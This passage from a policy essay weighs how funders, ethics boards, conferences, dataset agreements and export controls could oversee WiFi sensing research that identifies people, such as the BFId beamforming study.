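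Publishing sensing research doesn't always help defenders more than publishing biology research does. GAO notes that the 2012 bird flu papers identified mutations that might let the virus spread through the air, and scientists now look for signs of adaptation to mammals in the strain infecting US dairy cattle. Sensing research can lead to equally practical defences, such as turning off beamforming, but most people will never hear of them. The WiFi standards group had also begun work on encrypting beamforming reports in 2022, so it already knew they were worth protecting before *BFId* was published.

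### The case for reviewing sensing research before funding

Nobody can withdraw a surveillance method once it is public, and the equipment it exploits may stay in use for a decade or more. If a project is reviewed before it is funded, researchers can still change the experiment easily, and they have to consider misuse before they have results they want to publish.

The 2026 policy shows that a government can define risky research by its outcome instead of listing every hazard. In sensing, the outcomes could include identifying people through a wall, recognising them without earlier recordings, or making an existing attack work on ordinary equipment. This definition would cover a new signal, such as BFI, as soon as someone proposed using it to achieve one of those outcomes.

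Such reviews need not create much work. Only one of the earlier CSI systems that Todt and colleagues list had more than 50 participants, so a threshold at that number would have selected very few projects. But it would have missed XModal-ID, which could match people to video without earlier WiFi recordings, although it chose between only six people. A useful definition would therefore have to depend on what a method makes possible as well as how many people it can distinguish.

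Review would be most valuable for large datasets. Todt and colleagues want WiFi recordings of thousands of people to test identification properly, but say collecting them is beyond ordinary academic resources and would require help from industry. A funder that pays for part of such a project would have real influence over it. The recordings could also help other people build identification systems, so a project meant to measure the risk of identification might also increase it.

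### The case against

A funding rule would least affect those most likely to misuse sensing. Stalkers and authoritarian governments don't apply for research grants, and companies can develop the same methods with their own money. Comcast and several other companies already sell WiFi sensing. Strict rules for universities could make it harder for independent researchers to check what companies' equipment reveals, and leave the companies knowing more about it than the researchers do.

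A long review would also delay warnings. The US pause on gain-of-function research was probably still in force in December 2026, which would mean it had lasted about a year and a half. A pause of that length starting in November 2024, when the Karlsruhe team made its recordings, would have delayed the experiment until about May 2026. Meanwhile, manufacturers would have kept selling devices that broadcast unencrypted reports. The US target for federal review is much shorter, at 90 days, but the institution's own work would add to that.

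A broad definition could discourage useful research, as the tuberculosis projects suggest. The same WiFi measurements can help detect a fall, monitor breathing or identify a person. Some researchers might avoid the subject if they couldn't tell which proposals would need review. Those who study attacks to prevent them would have the most reason to avoid it.

Supporters could answer that a review doesn't have to end in a ban or take months. But a lighter review would give up the strongest part of the biological system, the funder's power to stop an experiment. That is acceptable for most sensing research. The main reason to use that power in biology is that a single experiment could cause a catastrophe, and nothing comparable is likely to happen in a WiFi laboratory.

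### Which parts transfer

The written risk assessment transfers well from biology to sensing research. A funder could require one from any project that meets a capability-based definition, which would include examples of what does and doesn't count. The researchers would say who could use the method, how many existing devices it would affect and whether anyone could fix those devices. Someone outside the team should check a sample of the projects whose researchers reported no risk.

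A mitigation plan would also suit sensing research, but its contents would differ. For a project like *BFId*, conditions on testing, disclosure and data would be more useful than physical containment and secrecy, which would do little. The plan could, for example, require the team to run a test on a later day, give early notice to the people who can change the product or standard, and limit who receives identifiable recordings. The funder could pay for this work and withhold part of the grant until the team has done it.

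Biological oversight's practice of listing dangerous items doesn't carry over to sensing devices, and neither does a general power to forbid experiments that show what installed equipment can already do. Funders should be more willing to refuse a project that would create a new surveillance tool for others to use, such as a public model trained to recognise people across buildings and days. A university team could often measure the risk of such a model without releasing it.

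A funder could test a draft definition on existing WiFi studies before adopting it. Several reviewers could separately apply it to the 39 earlier CSI and BFI systems that Todt and colleagues list. If the reviewers often disagreed or flagged nearly every system, the wording would need more work. The funder could also publish its decisions and reasons from the start. In 2026, GAO was still urging the US health department to publish its own.

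## Ethics review, restricted data and export control

Others besides funders can oversee sensing research. University ethics boards examine plans for experiments, conferences decide which results to publish, researchers choose who may have their data, and governments control some exports. To prevent harm from surveillance, oversight has to happen before anyone deploys a method and cover companies as well as universities. It should also leave researchers free to study attacks so that others can defend against them. None of the existing arrangements does all three.

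| Form of oversight | When it acts | Reach in industry | Effect on defensive research |
|---|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | Before researchers record participants | Little | Usually small |
| Review of effects on society | Before a university releases a grant | Almost none | Depends on the panel |
| Conference ethics rules | After the experiment, before publication | Companies that publish | Usually small |
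| Signed dataset agreement | When someone requests recordings | Excludes commercial use | Helps academics, but may exclude manufacturers |
| Export control | Before a product leaves the territory | Exporters only | Serious under the 2013 rules, smaller since 2017 |

### Ethics boards and the Common Rule

Most US universities have an ethics committee known as an institutional review board. The main rules these boards apply are called the Common Rule, and they cover research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund. The US health department's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires a board to check, before approving a study, that researchers will minimise the risks to participants, normally obtain their informed consent and, where appropriate, protect their privacy.

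Under the rule, a board also "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". It can therefore ask how a team will store recordings of people walking, but not whether a government might use the finished method on protesters.

A board considers benefits more broadly than risks. It weighs the importance of the knowledge that a study is likely to produce, so a team could count the scientific value of showing that WiFi can identify people, but the board would have to ignore most of what others might do with the method. The restriction still has a reasonable purpose, because long-range effects are hard to predict and a local committee that could reject a study for its possible effect on public policy would have a lot of power over controversial subjects.

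SACHRP, the health department's advisory committee on research ethics, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that review boards try to reduce harm to people outside a study if the risk is more than minimal and the harm follows directly from the research. One of its examples is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. A board should consider whether the study could stigmatise these families, but not whether the results might later lead the authorities to put such families under more surveillance, because that depends on decisions by other people.

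In a WiFi study, a board could therefore ask about neighbours or passers-by whom the equipment might record without their agreement. SACHRP mentions a similar problem with wearable sensors in public places. But the board's remit would not cover the later sale of the method to a police force. SACHRP also acknowledges that research on data that cannot identify individuals may escape review, even if the published findings harm a group. A team that trains an identification system on somebody else's unnamed recordings might escape review this way, depending on whether its university regards gait as identifying.

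*BFId* was a German project, so the Common Rule did not apply to it, but its ethics approval had similar limits. The Karlsruhe ethics commission approved the collection of data from volunteers. Todt and colleagues told participants in writing that the study would record biometric data, and reminded them that they could withdraw at any time. The paper's ethics section covers only these participants and their recordings, and possible harm to everyone else is discussed in a separate section on the threat the attack poses.

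Ethics boards review research early and seldom obstruct defensive work, because participants can usually consent. Apart from the limit on considering long-range effects, their main weakness is that a company developing a sensing product with its own money usually doesn't need approval under the Common Rule.

### Reviewing effects on society

Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to cover the risks that ethics boards leave out. It began in 2020 with a grant programme for AI research, and works as follows:

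1. The grant programme selects the proposals it wants to fund on their scientific merit.
2. Each selected team writes a short statement of the risks its project poses to society, to particular groups and to other parts of the world, and explains how it will reduce them.
3. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement, and may ask the team to discuss it or revise it.
4. The university releases the money once the team has completed the process.

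In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, published an evaluation of its first year, during which the panel reviewed 41 proposals. All 26 researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the process again, and 15 of them (58%) thought it had influenced the design of their project. The panel's most common concerns included harm to minority groups and dual use.

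These results show that researchers will accept such a review, which was uncertain beforehand. They are much weaker evidence that the review reduces harm. The survey was small, the researchers were judging their own projects, and nobody compared the projects with similar unreviewed ones. The panel also eventually approved every proposal, perhaps because its advice solved the problems, or perhaps because its members were reluctant to refuse colleagues.

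The Stanford model would suit a project like *BFId* better than an ethics board does, because the panel can discuss people who never enter the laboratory. The panel can also ask for a change, such as a test on a later day, without stopping the work. But the model covers only teams that apply to a participating programme, so companies and professors with other funding can ignore it.

### Conference ethics rules

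Conferences have some influence over companies, because many corporate researchers want to publish. In 2020, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the possible effects of their work on society, including harmful ones. It rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year after specialists reviewed them. The following year, it replaced this requirement with a checklist.

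Security conferences have long published papers on attacks, so their rules focus on how researchers conduct and report the work. Many of these rules draw on the Menlo Report, published by the US Department of Homeland Security in 2012. The report adapts the principles of medical research ethics to computing and says that researchers should consider everyone a study might affect, including people who are not participants. Since 2025, the USENIX Security conference has required every submission to discuss ethics. Such rules can encourage coordinated vulnerability disclosure without preventing anyone from studying an attack.

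But conference reviewers see the work only after the experiment is over. In 2015, Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster presented Encore, a system that measured internet censorship by making the browsers of people visiting ordinary websites try to load pages that their governments might block. It did not ask the visitors for permission. The ethics boards at two universities had declined to review the project formally because they did not regard it as research on human subjects. The programme committee of the networking conference SIGCOMM worried about the risk to the visitors, but their browsers had already made the requests by the time it reviewed the paper. The committee accepted the paper and attached a statement of its ethical concerns.

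Security reviewers never see most WiFi identification research. Of the 24 earlier systems that Todt and colleagues compare, only one, 3D-ID, appeared at a security conference. The others appeared mainly in networking, sensing and engineering conferences and journals. A strict rule at security conferences would therefore apply mostly to researchers who already describe their work as an attack.

### From vision papers to surveillance patents

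Oversight of academic research can affect industry indirectly if companies build on published papers. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and colleagues (Nature, 2025), examined this connection for software that interprets images. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, the researchers analysed more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents. Nature Asia reports that in a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people.

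An earlier version of the study, Kalluri (2023), linked computer-vision research to more than 11,000 surveillance patents. At 74% of the institutions whose papers had contributed to later patents, most of those papers had contributed to surveillance patents. The same was true of 83% of countries, so the pattern is not limited to a few laboratories.

Many patented inventions never reach the market, however, and an inventor may cite a paper as background without relying on it. Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) also describes most of the patents as ones that "can be used in surveillance technologies", which is a much broader group than patents for products whose purpose is surveillance. It could include software that stops a car from hitting pedestrians, since that software also has to detect people. The study is good evidence that computer vision and surveillance are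 closely connected, but it does not cover WiFi and cannot show how much surveillance any particular paper made possible.

Kalluri and colleagues also found that researchers often use language that hides the connection. In computer vision, "object detection" can mean finding people as well as cars or chairs. Myra Cheng, who worked on the study, argues in 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that calling people objects makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for them.

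### Sensing systems that claim to protect privacy

WiFi researchers, by contrast, often mention privacy as a reason to use their systems. Todt and colleagues cite nine papers that describe sensing systems as "privacy-preserving" and three that make similar claims. Ten of these 12 papers present systems that identify people, all of them among the 24 such systems that Todt and colleagues list. The developers of LW-WiID, one of these systems, wrote that it avoided "personal privacy invasion". In the single-session *MultiGait* tests, it identified the walker at least 97.9% of the time.

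The claim is partly true. A WiFi recording contains no picture of anyone's face or body, and a person looking at the raw numbers would learn almost nothing. Many people would reasonably prefer a WiFi fall detector to a camera in their bathroom. But a model can find patterns that a person can't, and people in the room are less likely to notice a router than a camera.

Researchers and manufacturers have made the same claim about other sensors. In *MultiGait*, Todt and colleagues cite examples for thermal cameras, radar and lidar. In their tests, lidar and depth cameras recognised returning participants at least as well as video did. One likely reason is that the video systems used only the outline of the body, which the other sensors can also record. The results show that replacing cameras with lidar would not make people anonymous. They do not show that lidar is as revealing as video in every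 respect, because a video system that also used faces might have done better.

Researchers who believe a system preserves privacy may report no risk, so a review form should ask whether the system, or someone else with its data, could tell people apart, rather than whether the project threatens privacy. Journals and conferences could also require researchers who call a system privacy-preserving to say what it protects and test how well an attacker could identify people from its data. Reviewers already expect evidence for claims about accuracy, and this requirement would not stop anyone from publishing research that demonstrates an attack.

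### The BFId dataset agreement

Researchers can also publish a method but restrict access to the recordings behind it. Of the 197 participants in *BFId*, 181 agreed to let other scientists use their data. *Dataset to BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2026) provides the recordings as a 64.1 GB encrypted archive. To get the access credentials, a researcher must upload a signed agreement through the request form on KIT's *BFId Dataset* page.

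KIT's *BFId Dataset Release Agreement* limits the data to academic research. Recipients may not modify the recordings or pass them on, even to another department of their own university. Every user must sign separately, and students and postdoctoral researchers without a permanent contract also need a permanent staff member's signature. Recipients must cite the paper, should send KIT a copy of anything they publish using the data, and must cover the institute's losses if their use of the data leads to a legal claim.

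The agreement has some surprising gaps. It does not forbid recipients from trying to identify the participants. It also doesn't set a date for deleting the data, specify how to store it securely, or say whether someone who trains a model on the recordings may share the model. European data protection law fills some of these gaps, but recipients elsewhere may not be subject to it. The release policy for *MultiGait* is slightly stricter in one respect, because Todt and colleagues ask applicants without a current or recent research post to outline what they plan to do.

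Two of the restrictions could also hinder defensive research. The ban on commercial use could stop a chip maker from using the recordings to test whether a change to its beamforming reports hides people's identities. Read literally, the ban on modification would even stop an academic from adding noise to the recordings to test a defence. KIT probably did not intend this, since the *MultiGait* agreement contains the same ban even though the data is meant to help develop anonymisation methods. A clause expressly allowing defensive testing would remove the doubt.

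The agreement is a small obstacle for someone who wants to build a surveillance system, because recording new data is fairly cheap. *Wi-BFI*, by Haque, Meneghello and Restuccia, presents a tool for extracting beamforming feedback from commercial devices, so a newcomer does not have to write one. The 199 participants in *MultiGait* received about €3,900 in total, at €15 for a first session and €10 for each later one. A company could also record its own employees on its own premises.

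The agreement therefore does much more to protect the participants than to slow the technology. That protection is still worthwhile, because nobody can reliably withdraw a dataset after an open release. In 2014, researchers at Duke University filmed more than 2,000 people on campus and later published the footage as DukeMTMC, a dataset for recognising people across cameras. Duke found that the team had broken the terms of its ethics approval by filming outdoors and by releasing the data without restrictions. The team took the dataset down in 2019, but other researchers kept using copies.

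Restricting access to recordings would slow the technology more if they were hard to replace, for example because they covered thousands of people over many months.

### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar rules

Export control is the only one of these instruments aimed mainly at companies. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which each member controls through its own laws. In December 2013, after reports that Western companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the members added items related to "intrusion software", which is software that evades a device's protections to extract data or run someone else's instructions.

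The members listed the products used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The control on technology caused most of the trouble, because technology includes technical knowledge. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to show the manufacturer exactly how to exploit it. If the manufacturer was abroad, sending that explanation might require an export licence.

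In May 2015, the US government proposed a particularly broad version of the rules. Security companies and researchers objected that waiting for licences would delay repairs and discourage people from reporting flaws. Later that year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Japan that paid researchers to demonstrate flaws, which the organisers then reported to manufacturers. The company cited the legal complexity of the Wassenaar rules. It is hard to know how many other reports the rules prevented, but the complaint was plausible because the rules' wording covered ordinary defensive work.

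The United States dropped its proposal and asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017, the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. They kept the controls on products that create or deliver intrusion software, but replaced the broad wording about operating or communicating with it with the narrower "command and control". New US rules took effect in March 2022, with an exception that allows many cybersecurity exports without an individual licence. Defensive researchers waited four years for the international exemption and more than eight for the final US rules.

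### Cyber-surveillance under EU law

The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 covers a broader range of surveillance products. It defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Exporters always need authorisation for those on the EU's control list, such as certain equipment for intercepting mobile phones.

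A product that is not on the list still needs authorisation if a national authority informs the exporter that the product may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that discovers such a purpose through its own checks must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation. This rule could cover a new sensing product before any government adds it to a list.

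Ordinary WiFi routers fall outside the definition because manufacturers design them to provide internet access. A general-purpose AI model falls outside it for a similar reason, even if it could help someone write software for WiFi surveillance. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of an item's design, though not necessarily its only possible use. A device designed to identify people from their neighbours' beamforming reports would probably qualify, because WiFi is a telecommunication system and the people identified would not know they were being watched.

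The definition therefore suits latent capabilities poorly, because they go beyond what the designer intended. A buyer abroad could import ordinary laptops, download published code and assemble the same system without importing anything specially designed for surveillance. The regulation also does not normally restrict sales within the EU, so a company could sell the finished device to an employer in another member state without an export licence.

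Extending the definition to everything capable of covert surveillance would cover most routers, phones and laptops. It could also repeat the mistake of 2013, because researchers in different countries would need permission to exchange the code and recordings they use to test defences. The present wording avoids that problem and can still cover a company that turns such a capability into a product. A manufacturer that developed software to identify people through its routers might need a licence to export the software to a police force outside the EU, but it could normally export the routers without one.
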